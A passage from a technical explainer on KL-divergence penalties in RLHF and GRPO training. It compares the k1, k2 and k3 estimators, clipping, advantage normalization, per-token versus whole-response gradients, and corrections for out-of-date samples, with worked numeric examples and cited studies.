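The model trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an even mixture of the two, won most often, and k1 did worse than no penalty at all. The ranking was quite different for closeness to the reference, which win rates don't measure. Sun and colleagues calculated the true divergence over the whole vocabulary on 28,000 sampled tokens. It rose throughout training in every version, fastest with k3 or no penalty and more slowly with k1 or k2. By step 180, the model without a penalty had six times the divergence of the model trained with k1.

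The k3 result fits the derivation, because k3's two components largely cancel near the reference. The k2 result conflicts with the two-token example as first set up, in which k2 pushes the policy away from the reference. The k2 result could be explained if much of the policy's movement was toward tokens that the reference seldom uses, since k2 resists such movement about twice as strongly as k3 does. This is a guess, because the study did not examine which tokens had changed. LoRA may also have limited the drift by itself, and the researchers lacked the hardware to repeat the comparison with all the weights trainable.

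### Clipping on both sides

A gentler way to limit extreme values is to clip the log-ratio to between −τ and τ for some threshold τ. With τ = 1 in the two-token example, A keeps its penalty of 0.588 and B's bonus is clipped to 1. The gradient is then +0.143, or 72% of the true value, compared with 27% with clamping at zero.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyzed this version, with clipping applied to the log-ratio of the whole response. They asked how far the penalized reward that a developer measures on a finite sample can lie from the one the developer really wants to know. Two terms in their bound depend on τ. The first is the sampling error, which is at most

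(1 + 2βτ) · α, where α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)

for n prompts with K responses each and a probability δ that the bound fails. A smaller τ narrows the range of the penalty and therefore reduces this error. The second term is the average amount that clipping cuts off:

β · E[ max(0, |log-ratio| − τ) ]

It grows as τ shrinks, and more data does not reduce it, because the clipped objective is a different objective.

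Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that the best τ is the threshold at which the share of clipped responses equals 2α, regardless of β. For 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, that share is 14%. With 10,000 prompts it falls to 4.4%, so larger samples need less clipping. In practice a developer would sort the absolute log-ratios in the batch and read off the threshold. Tang and colleagues note that choosing τ this way is a heuristic, because their bound assumes a threshold chosen before seeing the data.

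The rule is also about measuring an objective, and the analysis does not cover the direction of the gradient. With fewer than 20 prompts in the same setting, the rule sets τ to zero. This gives the tightest bound on the measurement error, but in training it would remove the penalty entirely.

### How advantage normalization can cancel β

Even with unclipped k1 in the reward, β may not control the strength of the penalty, because many training programs normalize the reward afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe the usual order as subtracting the penalty from the grader's score, then normalizing the combined reward with its mean and standard deviation. PPO-style methods compute these over the whole batch, while GRPO computes them within each group.

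Suppose the code applies GRPO's normalization to a combined reward. For response i in a group, with grader's score R_i and penalty k_i, the advantage is

A_i = ( (R_i − β·k_i) − mean(R − β·k) ) / std(R − β·k)

If every response in the group gets the same score, R disappears from the numerator and doesn't affect the standard deviation. What remains is

A_i = −β · (k_i − mean(k)) / (β · std(k)) = −(k_i − mean(k)) / std(k)

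The coefficient has cancelled. A penalty with β = 0.001 now has the same effect on this group as one with β = 0.1.

Suppose the grader gives full marks to four responses from the two-token example, A, A, A and B. With k1 in the reward, the advantages are −0.5 for each A and +1.5 for B, whatever the value of β. GRPO would assign the same advantages without a penalty if B were the only correct answer. With k2 or k3 the signs are reversed, and the group pushes the policy away from B just as strongly.

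Groups with equal scores are common when the grader only marks answers right or wrong, because the policy always gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Such groups normally have zero advantages and contribute nothing to the update, but adding a penalty to the reward makes them produce full-sized updates based entirely on the penalty.

If the scores in a group differ, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their balance within the group does not change. But the factor differs between groups. If β is 0.001 and two of the four answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.58 and the effective coefficient on k1 is about 0.0017. In the group with equal scores, the coefficient is 0.91, over 500 times as large. The overall strength of the penalty therefore depends on how many groups have equal scores, which changes as the policy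 learns.

The source code of verl, an open-source training library, contains this calculation. Its GRPO function also adds 0.000001 to the group's standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this constant is far too small to preserve β in ordinary use. If the responses' log-ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.01 nats and β is 0.001, the advantages still reach 91% of their full size. At the start of training, differences of this size may be mostly noise, but the code would scale them up to produce updates as large as those from a real difference in quality.

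Dividing by a small standard deviation also causes problems without a KL penalty. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that the division amplifies advantages too much when rewards are tightly clustered, and that leaving it out made training more stable. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The rewards are ten times as far apart in the first group, yet both groups get advantages of −1, 0 and 1. In that study's test, replacing the division with a fixed scaling factor led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

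A switch in verl keeps β meaningful by turning off the division by the group's standard deviation and leaving only the subtraction of the mean, as in Dr. GRPO. The penalty then has the same coefficient in every group. *REINFORCE++* (2025) puts k1 in the reward but normalizes over the whole batch, typically around 1,000 responses instead of the four or eight in a group. All prompts then share the same divisor, so the ratio of reward to penalty stays the same throughout the batch. β would cancel only if the grader gave every response in the batch the same score.

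A developer can also normalize the grader's score alone and apply k1 afterwards, as a separate multiplier of the score function. This fixes the penalty's strength but not the reward's. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, analyzes this imbalance for a KL term kept outside the normalized reward. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward's contribution relative to the penalty. A value of β tuned with this division is too strong without it, so *Plan-R1* replaces the division with a constant scale.

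*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning after pretraining, advises developers to put k1 in the reward until training libraries correct their loss-based versions of the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the two settings this takes in verl, one that moves the penalty into the reward and one that selects k1 as the formula. Its own runs with k1 in the reward did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. A standard GRPO run with these two settings also needs that division switched off, because otherwise β has no effect on groups where every answer gets the same score.

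## Adding the penalty to the loss

When the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself, which gives only the pathwise part of the gradient, E[∇k]. A penalty in the reward leaves this part out. The pathwise part averages to zero for k1 and is the correct gradient for k2. For k3, the formula GRPO uses, it pulls the policy toward the reference but minimizes the forward KL instead of the reverse KL.

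These results assume the policy's output is a single choice, sampled on-policy. Long responses and out-of-date samples need further corrections, which the next section covers.

### What automatic differentiation produces

All three estimates depend on the policy's weights only through the log-ratio, s = log(π/π_ref). The reference is frozen, so ∇s = ∇log π, and the chain rule gives

∇k = (dk/ds) · ∇log π

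The coefficient on the score function is therefore the slope of the estimate, not its value:

k1 = s has slope 1

k2 = s²/2 has slope s = log(π/π_ref)

k3 = e^(−s) − 1 + s has slope 1 − e^(−s) = 1 − π_ref/π

Training minimizes the loss, so a positive coefficient makes the sampled token less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. Averaging over the policy's own samples gives

E[∇k1] = E[∇log π] = 0

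E[∇k2] = E[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

E[∇k3] = E[∇log π] − E[(π_ref/π) · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The last line uses the same cancellation that added an unwanted forward-KL term, with the wrong sign, when k3 was in the reward. In the loss, the forward-KL term has the right sign, but it is the only term.

In the two-token example, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The gradient is then 0.09 times the difference between the coefficients on A and B. The table compares this gradient with the one from a penalty in the reward.

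| Estimate | Coefficient on A (loss) | Coefficient on B (loss) | Gradient in loss | Gradient in reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.198 | +0.198 |
| k2 | 0.588 | −1.609 | +0.198 | −0.101 | +0.097 |
| k3 | 0.444 | −4 | +0.400 | −0.202 | +0.198 |

The sum of the two gradients is the true gradient of the estimate's average. For k1 and k3, that average is the reverse KL, so both sums equal the correct value of +0.198. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that developers can get this sum on-policy by adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss. Doing so with k2 would halve the pull in the example, because the average of k2 is not the KL divergence.

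The problem comes from estimating the divergence with samples. If the code instead computes the divergence between the two next-token distributions at a position by summing over the vocabulary, the policy's probabilities appear explicitly in the sum, and differentiating it gives the correct gradient for that position. Tang and Munos use this exact gradient as their standard of comparison wherever they can compute it.

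### Why k1 has no effect

The derivative of k1 does not depend on the reference model. Since k1 is log π − log π_ref and the second term has no trainable weights, differentiation leaves only ∇log π. Changing the reference would leave every update the same, although the penalty in the training log would change.

Adding β · k1 to the loss has the same effect as lowering every advantage by β. With β = 0.04, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.96 and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.04. This doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates noisier. Liu and colleagues describe it as the inverse of subtracting a baseline, which centers the rewards to reduce noise.

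The noise is largest relative to the correct gradient when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the correct gradient is 0.02, but k1 in the loss produces a gradient of magnitude about 0.5 on each token, with a sign that depends on which token is sampled. The noise is less pronounced far from the reference. In the exact test on binary sequences in *A Comedy of Estimators*, the gradient from k1 in the loss had fairly low variance but high bias.

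Tang and Munos tested the penalties without a reward on their problem with 100 possible outcomes. They started the policy away from the reference and used four samples per update. The divergence rose with k1 in the loss, probably because the noise made the weights drift randomly. It fell with the correct gradient, and fell more slowly with k3 in the loss.

### Why k2 works

k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward both multiply the score function by the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues proved that the two have the same expected gradient on-policy. Before any baseline or normalization, they also agree on every individual sample. The stop-gradient expression sg(log(π/π_ref)) · log π is a third way to write the same update.

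Only k2 gives an unbiased gradient, even though it is the only biased estimate of the divergence. The bias is in its value, and differentiation uses only its slope. In the two-token example, k2 underestimates the divergence by 23%, but its slopes on A and B are exactly the two log-ratios. A developer who trains with k2 in the loss should therefore also log k1 or another unbiased estimate.

Squaring removes the sign, so k2 is positive on both tokens, which is why it pushed the policy the wrong way in the reward. Its slope keeps the sign and is positive on the overused token and negative on the neglected one. Adding k2 to the loss therefore makes the overused token less likely and the neglected token more likely.

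The two correct versions differ in practice because GRPO normalizes the reward before the update but not the separate loss term. This normalization can cancel β when k1 is in the reward, while k2 in the loss keeps its coefficient but has no baseline to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show how to add one by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples inside the stop-gradient, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. In their test with 100 outcomes, this reduced the noise only slightly.

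Liu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, has adopted k2 in the loss. They also cite ProRL, a 2025 method for long reasoning runs, which combines k2 in the loss with periodic resets of the reference model.

### Where k3's pull comes from

According to Liu and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* justified putting k3 in the loss by citing Schulman's post and the fact that k3 is unbiased. But an unbiased estimate of the KL doesn't necessarily have a derivative that is an unbiased estimate of the KL's gradient.

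Tang and Munos make this clear by scaling the control variate by a fixed number λ:

k_λ = log(π/π_ref) + λ · (π_ref/π − 1)

As a measurement, this is unbiased for every λ, including k1 (λ = 0) and k3 (λ = 1). When the code differentiates it in the loss, the log-ratio contributes nothing on average, and the control variate contributes everything:

E[∇k_λ] = λ · ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

In the two-token example, the gradient is 0.400 · λ. Doubling λ doubles the pull toward the reference, while λ = −1 pushes the policy away as hard as k3 pulls it back. The average penalty in the training log is 0.368 for every value of λ. The term that Schulman added to reduce the estimate's noise now supplies the penalty's entire gradient, and the size of that gradient depends on λ, which has no effect on what the estimate measures.

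One value of λ, the least noisy choice of 0.494, happens to give the right gradient here, 0.494 · 0.400 = +0.198. The estimate is then the same on both tokens, so the score-function part of the gradient, which the loss leaves out, is zero. With a real vocabulary, the match would not be exact.

### How hard k3 pulls on each token

Liu and colleagues compare the penalties by the coefficient each puts on the score function. The correct coefficient is log(π/π_ref), which results from putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. Putting k3 in the loss gives 1 − π_ref/π instead.

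| π/π_ref | Correct coefficient | Coefficient of k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

The two coefficients nearly agree when the models are close. If the policy has raised a token's probability by 10%, the correct coefficient is 0.095 and k3's is 0.091. The correct coefficient always exceeds k3's by the value of k3, which is never negative. Putting k3 in the loss therefore pushes down too weakly on tokens the policy has made more likely and pulls up too strongly on tokens it has made less likely.

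When the policy writes a token more often than the reference does, k3's coefficient levels off at 1, so a token written 100 times as often gets hardly more resistance than one written 10 times as often. Suppose a token keeps an advantage of 0.1 and β is 0.04. The correct penalty cancels this incentive once the log-ratio reaches 2.5, when the token is about 12 times as likely as under the reference. k3 can never cancel it, because its coefficient multiplied by β stays below 0.04. The reverse KL should resist this kind of movement most strongly, since it includes strange text that exploits a flaw in the grader.

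On suppressed tokens the coefficient grows in proportion to π_ref/π. Liu and colleagues warn that this can produce explosive updates, but a token with a huge coefficient is also one that the policy rarely samples. Multiplying the coefficient by the token's probability gives its average contribution:

π · (1 − π_ref/π) = π − π_ref

A token's average contribution can never be larger than 1 in size. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the coefficient is −99 but the average contribution is only −0.099. That is still more than 20 times the correct penalty's contribution of −0.0046. On average, k3 is much better than the reverse KL at restoring the probability of tokens the policy has nearly stopped producing, as expected of a forward-KL penalty.

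The average conceals a great deal of noise, however. Liu and colleagues show that k3's coefficient averages zero over the policy's samples and that its variance is

Var[1 − π_ref/π] = E[(π_ref/π)²] − 1 = χ²(π_ref‖π)

This is the chi-squared divergence, which can also make k3 unreliable as a measurement. In the two-token example, the variance of k3's coefficient is 1.78, compared with 0.43 for the correct coefficient. If B's probability falls from 10% to 1%, the variance rises to 24 for k3's coefficient and drops to 0.21 for the correct one.

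At that point k3's average gradient is +0.49, but few batches come close to it. A batch of 64 tokens has a 53% chance of containing no B, in which case the gradient is only 0.005. If B appears once, the gradient is about 0.76. The correction that should restore B therefore comes in occasional large updates. Many training programs cap the size of each update, and such a cap would mainly shrink these large ones.

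k3's pull doesn't err in a consistent direction, so changing β can't fix it. In the original example, where the policy has neglected B, its average gradient is about twice the correct one. When the two models trade places, so that the policy has taken up a token the reference seldom uses, k3 gives +0.400 again, but the correct value is +0.549.

### Where training ends up

Used alone, the forward and reverse KL have the same minimum because both are zero when the policy equals the reference. Adding a reward changes this, because the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on the shape of the penalty.

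At the optimum, no shift of probability between responses can improve the objective. This requires the reward minus β times the coefficient to be the same for every response. With the correct coefficient,

R − β · log(π/π_ref) = constant

and solving for π gives the optimum under the reverse KL:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the code would still have to divide by the total to make the probabilities sum to one. With k3's coefficient the condition is

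R − β · (1 − π_ref/π) = constant

which gives the optimum under the forward KL:

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ* − R(y))

Tang and Munos give both solutions. The number λ* makes the probabilities sum to one and is unrelated to the λ that scales the control variate. It has no general formula, but a simple numerical search can find it.

Averaging the condition for k3 over the policy shows that λ* equals the policy's average reward plus β. Because λ* must exceed every reward, no response that the reference can produce scores more than β above that average. For a grader that gives 0 or 1 and a β of 0.04, the optimal policy would be right more than 96% of the time on any question that the reference has a nonzero chance of answering correctly. Because the coefficient cannot exceed 1, the policy keeps moving toward a better response until that response's advantage falls below β.

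The greetings from the first section illustrate the difference. The reference answers "Hello" 50% of the time, "Hi" 49% and "Ahoy" 1%. The table gives the optimal probability of one greeting with β = 0.25, first when the grader scores "Ahoy" one point above the other greetings, then when it scores "Hi" one point below them.

| Grader | Reference | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
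|---|---|---|---|
| "Ahoy" earns one point more | 1% | 36% | 75% |
| "Hi" earns one point less | 49% | 1.7% | 10.7% |

The forward KL lets "Ahoy", the rare and highly rewarded greeting, make up most of the output, but it keeps more of "Hi", the common greeting that the grader scores low. If the extra point for "Ahoy" comes from a flaw in the reward model, the forward KL protects much less against that flaw at the same β. If the low score for "Hi" is wrong, the forward KL preserves more of what the reference could do.

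The two optima are nearly the same when the penalty is strong. With β = 5, "Ahoy" would have a probability of 1.22% under the reverse KL and 1.25% under the forward KL. A run that stays very close to its reference is therefore unlikely to show which penalty the code applied.

Tang and Munos tested where training takes the policy by adding random rewards to their 100-outcome problem. The policy started at the reference, and every version used the same estimate of the reward's gradient. They tracked KL(π‖π*), the policy's distance from the reverse-KL optimum. This distance is proportional to how far the policy falls short of the best value of the intended objective.

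With the correct penalty gradient, the policy's distance from the intended optimum generally fell, and it settled at a lower level with 16 or 64 samples per update than with 4. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy came no closer to that optimum than it had been at the start. Taking more samples did not fix this for k3, and the distance leveled off. But the k3 policy's distance from the forward-KL optimum kept falling as the number of samples grew, so training was converging on that optimum instead of the intended one.

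This test isolates the effect of the gradient unusually well because both optima are known exactly. But it gives little evidence of how much the difference matters for a language model, where the policy may stop far short of either optimum.

### A bug or a different regularizer

Tang and Munos consider it a bug to use k3 in the loss. They found that TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, differentiate a KL estimate, as does the published pseudocode for GRPO. They think that the developers meant to penalize the reverse KL, and that the code restrains the policy only because of an optional control variate.

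Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the divergence as a design choice. They start from the objective a developer wants and derive a loss with exactly that gradient. Their reference is the model that generated the current batch, so the importance weight is w = π/π_ref. The penalties for the two directions are then

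forward KL: −log π

reverse KL: w · log w

Both penalties average over text sampled from the reference, so the sampling distribution no longer depends on the weights being trained, and automatic differentiation gives the full gradient. Minimizing the forward penalty is ordinary maximum likelihood, which trains the policy to reproduce the sampled text.

Zhang and colleagues also derive "unnormalized" versions, which extend the KL divergence to quantities that don't sum to one by adding the difference between their totals. They show that the average of k3 is this unnormalized divergence. For two language models, both totals are one, so the added term is zero and the average is the ordinary reverse KL. k3 therefore measures the reverse KL correctly on average, but its derivative on the policy's samples is not a reverse-KL gradient. Zhang and colleagues also find that GRPO's penalty lacks an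 importance weight that the intended objective requires.

Their experiments suggest that a deliberate forward-KL penalty can work well. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and tested it on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The best scores for the unnormalized forward version were 61.8% on the 2024 problems and 48.7% on the 2025 problems, compared with 52.6% and 49.4% for the unnormalized reverse version. They regularly replaced the reference with the current policy during training, so the results do not show how well either penalty keeps a model near a fixed starting point. They also used a correctly weighted loss, so the experiments do not test k3 as GRPO applies it.

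The forward KL is a legitimate penalty for a developer who mainly wants to keep the policy from losing abilities or variety, but k3 is a poor way to apply it. The forward KL matters most for text that the reference produces and the policy has almost stopped producing, and the policy's own samples rarely contain that text. Sampling from the reference, or summing over the vocabulary at each position, would pull the policy toward the reference in the same way without relying on rare tokens with very large coefficients.

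A developer who wants the reverse KL can correct the loss by replacing k3 with k2. The same β may then be too strong or too weak, because the coefficients differ except near the reference. Even with k2 and an adjusted β, a loss on individual tokens doesn't account for their effect on the rest of the response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivative of k3 at each token omits this effect even when the samples are on-policy.

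### Bounded penalties

The correct coefficient also has no upper or lower limit, although it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded penalty for developers who value stability above fidelity to the KL divergence. Their example is the loss from MiniMax-01, a family of language models released in 2025, which they derive from the squared difference between the two models' probabilities:

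½ · Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))²

The penalty's gradient is the average of (π − π_ref) · ∇log π, so the coefficient on ∇log π is the difference between the two probabilities and always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-token example, the coefficients are 0.4 and −0.4, and the gradient is +0.072. This gradient has the correct sign but is only about a third as large as the reverse KL's.

This penalty depends on absolute changes in probability, whereas the KL divergence depends on ratios. If the policy raises a token's probability from 0.01% to 1%, the log-ratio is 4.6, but the MiniMax-01 coefficient is only 0.0099. A policy could therefore start using many individually rare tokens with little penalty. The formula is also unsuitable for whole responses, because their probabilities are usually so small under both models that the difference is practically zero. It makes sense only token by token, and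 only where large changes in the probabilities of common tokens are a greater concern than the appearance of rare ones.

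## Corrections for long responses and out-of-date samples

The gradients derived so far hold when the policy makes a single choice and the samples come from its current version. But responses can run to thousands of tokens, and the model that wrote them usually differs slightly from the one being trained. A penalty applied token by token leaves out the effect of an early token on later divergence. Out-of-date samples can make the penalty several times too strong or, with k1 in the loss, make it push the policy away from the sampled text. Both problems have exact corrections, but these are noisy for long responses, so most training code uses partial ones.

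### How a token affects the ones after it

Write s_t for the log-ratio of token t and g_t for its score function, ∇log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}). The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the s_t, and its score function is the sum of the g_t. The correct gradient multiplies the two:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ (s₁ + … + s_T) · (g₁ + … + g_T) ]

Multiplying this out pairs every log-ratio with every score function. The pairs in which the log-ratio comes earlier than the score function average zero, because the earlier text fixes the log-ratio and g_t averages zero given that text. The remaining pairs are

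∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t g_t · (s_t + s_{t+1} + … + s_T) ]

Each token's score function must be multiplied by the sum of the log-ratios from that token on. A loss that applies k2 to each token separately gives only g_t · s_t. Amini and colleagues split the gradient in the same way, into one part that changes the divergence at each partial response and another that changes how often the policy reaches that partial response. The per-token loss leaves out the second part.

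Suppose the policy writes two tokens. The first is C or D, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After C, the two models give the same probabilities for the second token. After D, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and the reference gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.5 · 0.368 = 0.184 nats, all of it from responses that start with D.

The policy can reduce this by correcting its second choice or by writing D less often. The full gradient with respect to the log-odds of D is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.368 = +0.092, so training makes D less likely. The per-token gradient for the first token is zero because that token's own log-ratio is zero.

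The per-token and full gradients can even have opposite signs. If the reference gives D a probability of 55%, the per-token gradient is −0.050, which raises D's probability toward 55%. The later divergence still contributes +0.092, so the full gradient is +0.042, which lowers D's probability.

Without a reward, training with either version of the penalty can end with the policy equal to the reference, but adding a reward makes the two versions lead to different policies. Suppose both models again start at 50%, and the reward keeps the second choice at 90% and 10% but is the same on average after C and D. The full penalty would then lower the probability of D to 41%, while the per-token penalty would leave it at 50%.

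PPO normally avoids this fault when k1 is in the reward at every token, because a token's advantage accounts for later rewards, including their penalties. For a penalty in the loss, Tang and Munos give an estimate that multiplies the whole response's log-ratio by its whole score function. Code can produce this estimate by summing the log-ratios before squaring, because the derivative of ½(s₁ + … + s_T)² multiplies each token's log-ratio by every token's score function, whereas the derivative of ½(s₁² + … + s_T²) multiplies it only by the same token's.

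Adding up k3 over the tokens, as GRPO does, also fails to give the gradient of the forward KL between whole responses. Each term gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL at its position, but the text before that position comes from the policy, while the forward KL between whole responses averages over text from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the per-token k3 loss doesn't follow even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between responses.

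### Noise and baselines

The full gradient is noisier because each token's coefficient also depends on the randomly sampled tokens that follow. In the ten-token example, where earlier choices don't affect later ones, the extra terms add nothing to the gradient on average, but they roughly double the standard deviation of the first token's contribution, from 0.42 to 0.83.

Dropping the pairs that average zero helps. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this removes 499,500 of the million pairs. Tang and Munos call the result the cumulative estimate.

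Their leave-one-out baseline, the average log-ratio of the other samples, also works for whole responses. Suppose four responses have total log-ratios of 6, 2, 4 and 4 nats. The baseline for the first is (2 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3.33, so its coefficient falls from 6 to 2.67. The second response's coefficient becomes 2 − 4.67 = −2.67, and the other two become zero. Without the baseline, the penalty would lower the probability of all four responses, and most of that effect would cancel only when averaged over many batches.

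The two methods are hard to combine because the cumulative estimate would need a separate baseline for every position. In a distillation test by Tang and Munos, each method alone reduced the divergence faster than the plain response-level estimate did.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO's loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 2,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a token in a 200-token response. The KL penalty is therefore weaker on drift that appears mostly in long responses. The reward term is scaled down by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty within a response doesn't change.

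Dividing by response length has a different effect when the penalty is in the reward. If the code subtracts β times the average per-token log-ratio instead of the total, it divides the penalty by the length but leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. For a 400-token response, this is the same as dividing β by 400.

Averaging the log-ratio over tokens also gives the policy a way around the penalty. A response with a total log-ratio of 10 nats over 200 tokens averages 0.05 nats per token. Adding 200 tokens on which the two models agree halves the average without removing any of the divergence. A per-token penalty in the loss doesn't create this incentive, because its gradient doesn't include the effect of the policy's choices on length. A developer who wants to penalize the response-level KL should subtract the total log-ratio from the reward.

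### The Future-KL proposal

Yao and colleagues restore the missing terms in GRPO by changing the advantage of each token to

A_t = (R − mean(R)) / std(R) − β · (s_t + s_{t+1} + … + s_T)

with a stop-gradient around the whole expression. They call the method Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO). It needs about ten extra lines of code, since the log-ratios are already available and a running sum from the end of the response does the rest.

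The penalty stays outside the normalization, which would otherwise change its strength from question to question. If a grader marks answers right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability p, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes GRPO maximize 2 · arcsin √p on average instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If a weak penalty were inside the reward, the division would scale it up by the same factor.

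Yao and colleagues also object that a penalty on the total log-ratio gives every token in a response the same coefficient. Before normalization, this makes the gradient estimate noisier but still correct on average, because the log-ratios of the tokens preceding any given token average out.

FRPO has its own noise problem. The FRPO runs allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, with β = 0.01. If the log-ratios average 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on the first token of the longest responses is about 0.82, nearly as large as a typical advantage, while the penalty on the last token is 0.0001. Most of that 0.82 doesn't depend on which first token the policy chose, so it adds noise but has no effect on average. A baseline proportional to the remaining length should remove this part, but when the researchers tried one with k3 in place of the log-ratio, results did not improve overall.

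The tests of FRPO used three Qwen3 models trained on mathematics and measured the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. With the 30-billion-parameter model, FRPO reached 63.9% on the 2024 AIME problems and 45.2% on the 2025 problems, compared with 51.3% and 22.0% for GRPO with the penalty in the loss. With the 4-billion-parameter model, FRPO scored lower than the same version of GRPO, at 41.1% and 42.2% compared with 46.5% and 50.9%. Training collapsed in all three models when the penalty was included in the reward before normalization.

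Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the error bars come from resampling the answers, not from repeating the training. Besides including the future terms, FRPO puts its penalty inside the advantage, so PPO's importance weight multiplies it. The usual penalty in the loss has no such weight. The tests therefore can't show how much of the gain on the largest model came from the future terms.

### Why samples go out of date

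Samples most often go out of date because one batch is used for several updates. In the runs by Yao and colleagues, the policy answered 256 prompts at a time, and the code split them into four mini-batches of 64, one for each update. The policy had therefore changed three times before the fourth update.

Asynchronous training widens the gap between the model that generates the samples and the model being trained. Some machines generate text while others update the weights, so the text always comes from older weights. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes such a system, reports that the resulting instability can appear as a sudden or gradual drop in performance.

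Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are identical. Training systems usually generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the text is sampled from a slightly different policy than the one the training code computes. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) lists numerical error, differences in hardware and low-level code, and differences between the two implementations as causes of this mismatch.

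DeepSeek (2025) describes two larger mismatches in its report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A small numerical difference can change which experts the model selects, so training updates different weights from those that produced the token. DeepSeek's code records the selection during generation and repeats it in training.

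The other mismatch comes from top-p and top-k sampling. If the discarded tokens hold 5% of the probability, the generator makes each remaining token 1/0.95 times as likely as the full model does. Each sampled token then has an importance weight of 0.95 instead of 1, even if the policy hasn't changed. DeepSeek saves the list of allowed tokens at each position and applies the same restriction to the policy during training.

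### What stale samples do to the penalty

Return to the two-token example, in which the policy is at 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference at 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the samples come from an older policy, π_old, that also gave each token a probability of 0.5. A and B now appear equally often in the batch, although the current policy would write B only one time in ten. The score function is still 0.1 on A and −0.9 on B, so the average gradient for any pair of coefficients is

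0.5 · 0.1 · coefficient(A) − 0.5 · 0.9 · coefficient(B)

With k3 in the loss, the coefficients are 0.444 and −4, and the gradient is +1.82, compared with a true value of +0.198. The penalty still pulls toward the reference, but it is more than nine times too strong because the batch contains five times as many Bs as it should and k3's coefficient is larger in magnitude for B. With k2 in the loss, the gradient is +0.754, almost four times the true value.

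k1 in the loss has a coefficient of 1 on both tokens, which gives −0.40. The score function averages zero only over the policy's own samples. Over samples from another model, its average is

E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π)

Minimizing k1 therefore makes the sampled text less likely, which increases the divergence between the older policy and the current one. Here the older policy equals the reference, so the penalty also pushes the current policy away from the reference.

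This case is extreme, since few training runs would move a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 within a batch. With samples from a policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, k3 in the loss still gives +0.76 and k1 gives −0.10.

A penalty in the reward can also fail when its log-ratios are out of date. PPO's importance weights apply to the whole advantage, including the penalty, but code often calculates the log-ratios only once, when the batch arrives, so they compare the older policy with the reference. In the example those two are identical, so every penalty is zero and doesn't discourage the move from 0.5 to 0.9 until the next batch. Liu and colleagues advise recalculating the coefficient with the current policy on every pass over the batch.

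Tang and Munos point to the squared log-ratio of the whole response as a penalty that tolerates old samples without any weights. At the intended optimum, R − β · log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response. If the code subtracts the average of this quantity, every coefficient is zero at the optimum, whichever model generated the responses. Stale samples can therefore change the path and speed of training but not its optimum. This baseline is essential with stale samples because a constant multiplied by the score function no longer averages to zero.

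### Multiplying by the importance weight

The general correction for out-of-date samples is to weight each one by w = π/π_old. GRPO applies this weight to its reward term but not to its KL term. The original GRPO experiments were on-policy, but later code kept the unweighted KL term while taking several updates per batch.

The corrected penalty that Zhang and colleagues propose is w · k3, and DeepSeek adopted the same formula for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its average over the old samples is

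E_old[w · k3] = Σ_y π_old · (π/π_old) · k3 = Σ_y π · k3 = KL(π‖π_ref)

Because π_old is fixed, automatic differentiation finds the whole gradient, provided the code differentiates w along with k3. Since ∇w = w · ∇log π, the product rule gives

∇(w · k3) = w · (1 − r) · ∇log π + w · (r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

k3 in the loss already had the first term, the pathwise part, but lacked the second, the score-function part. The terms involving only r cancel, leaving the correct coefficient times the importance weight on every sample. The table gives the average gradients in the example with stale samples.

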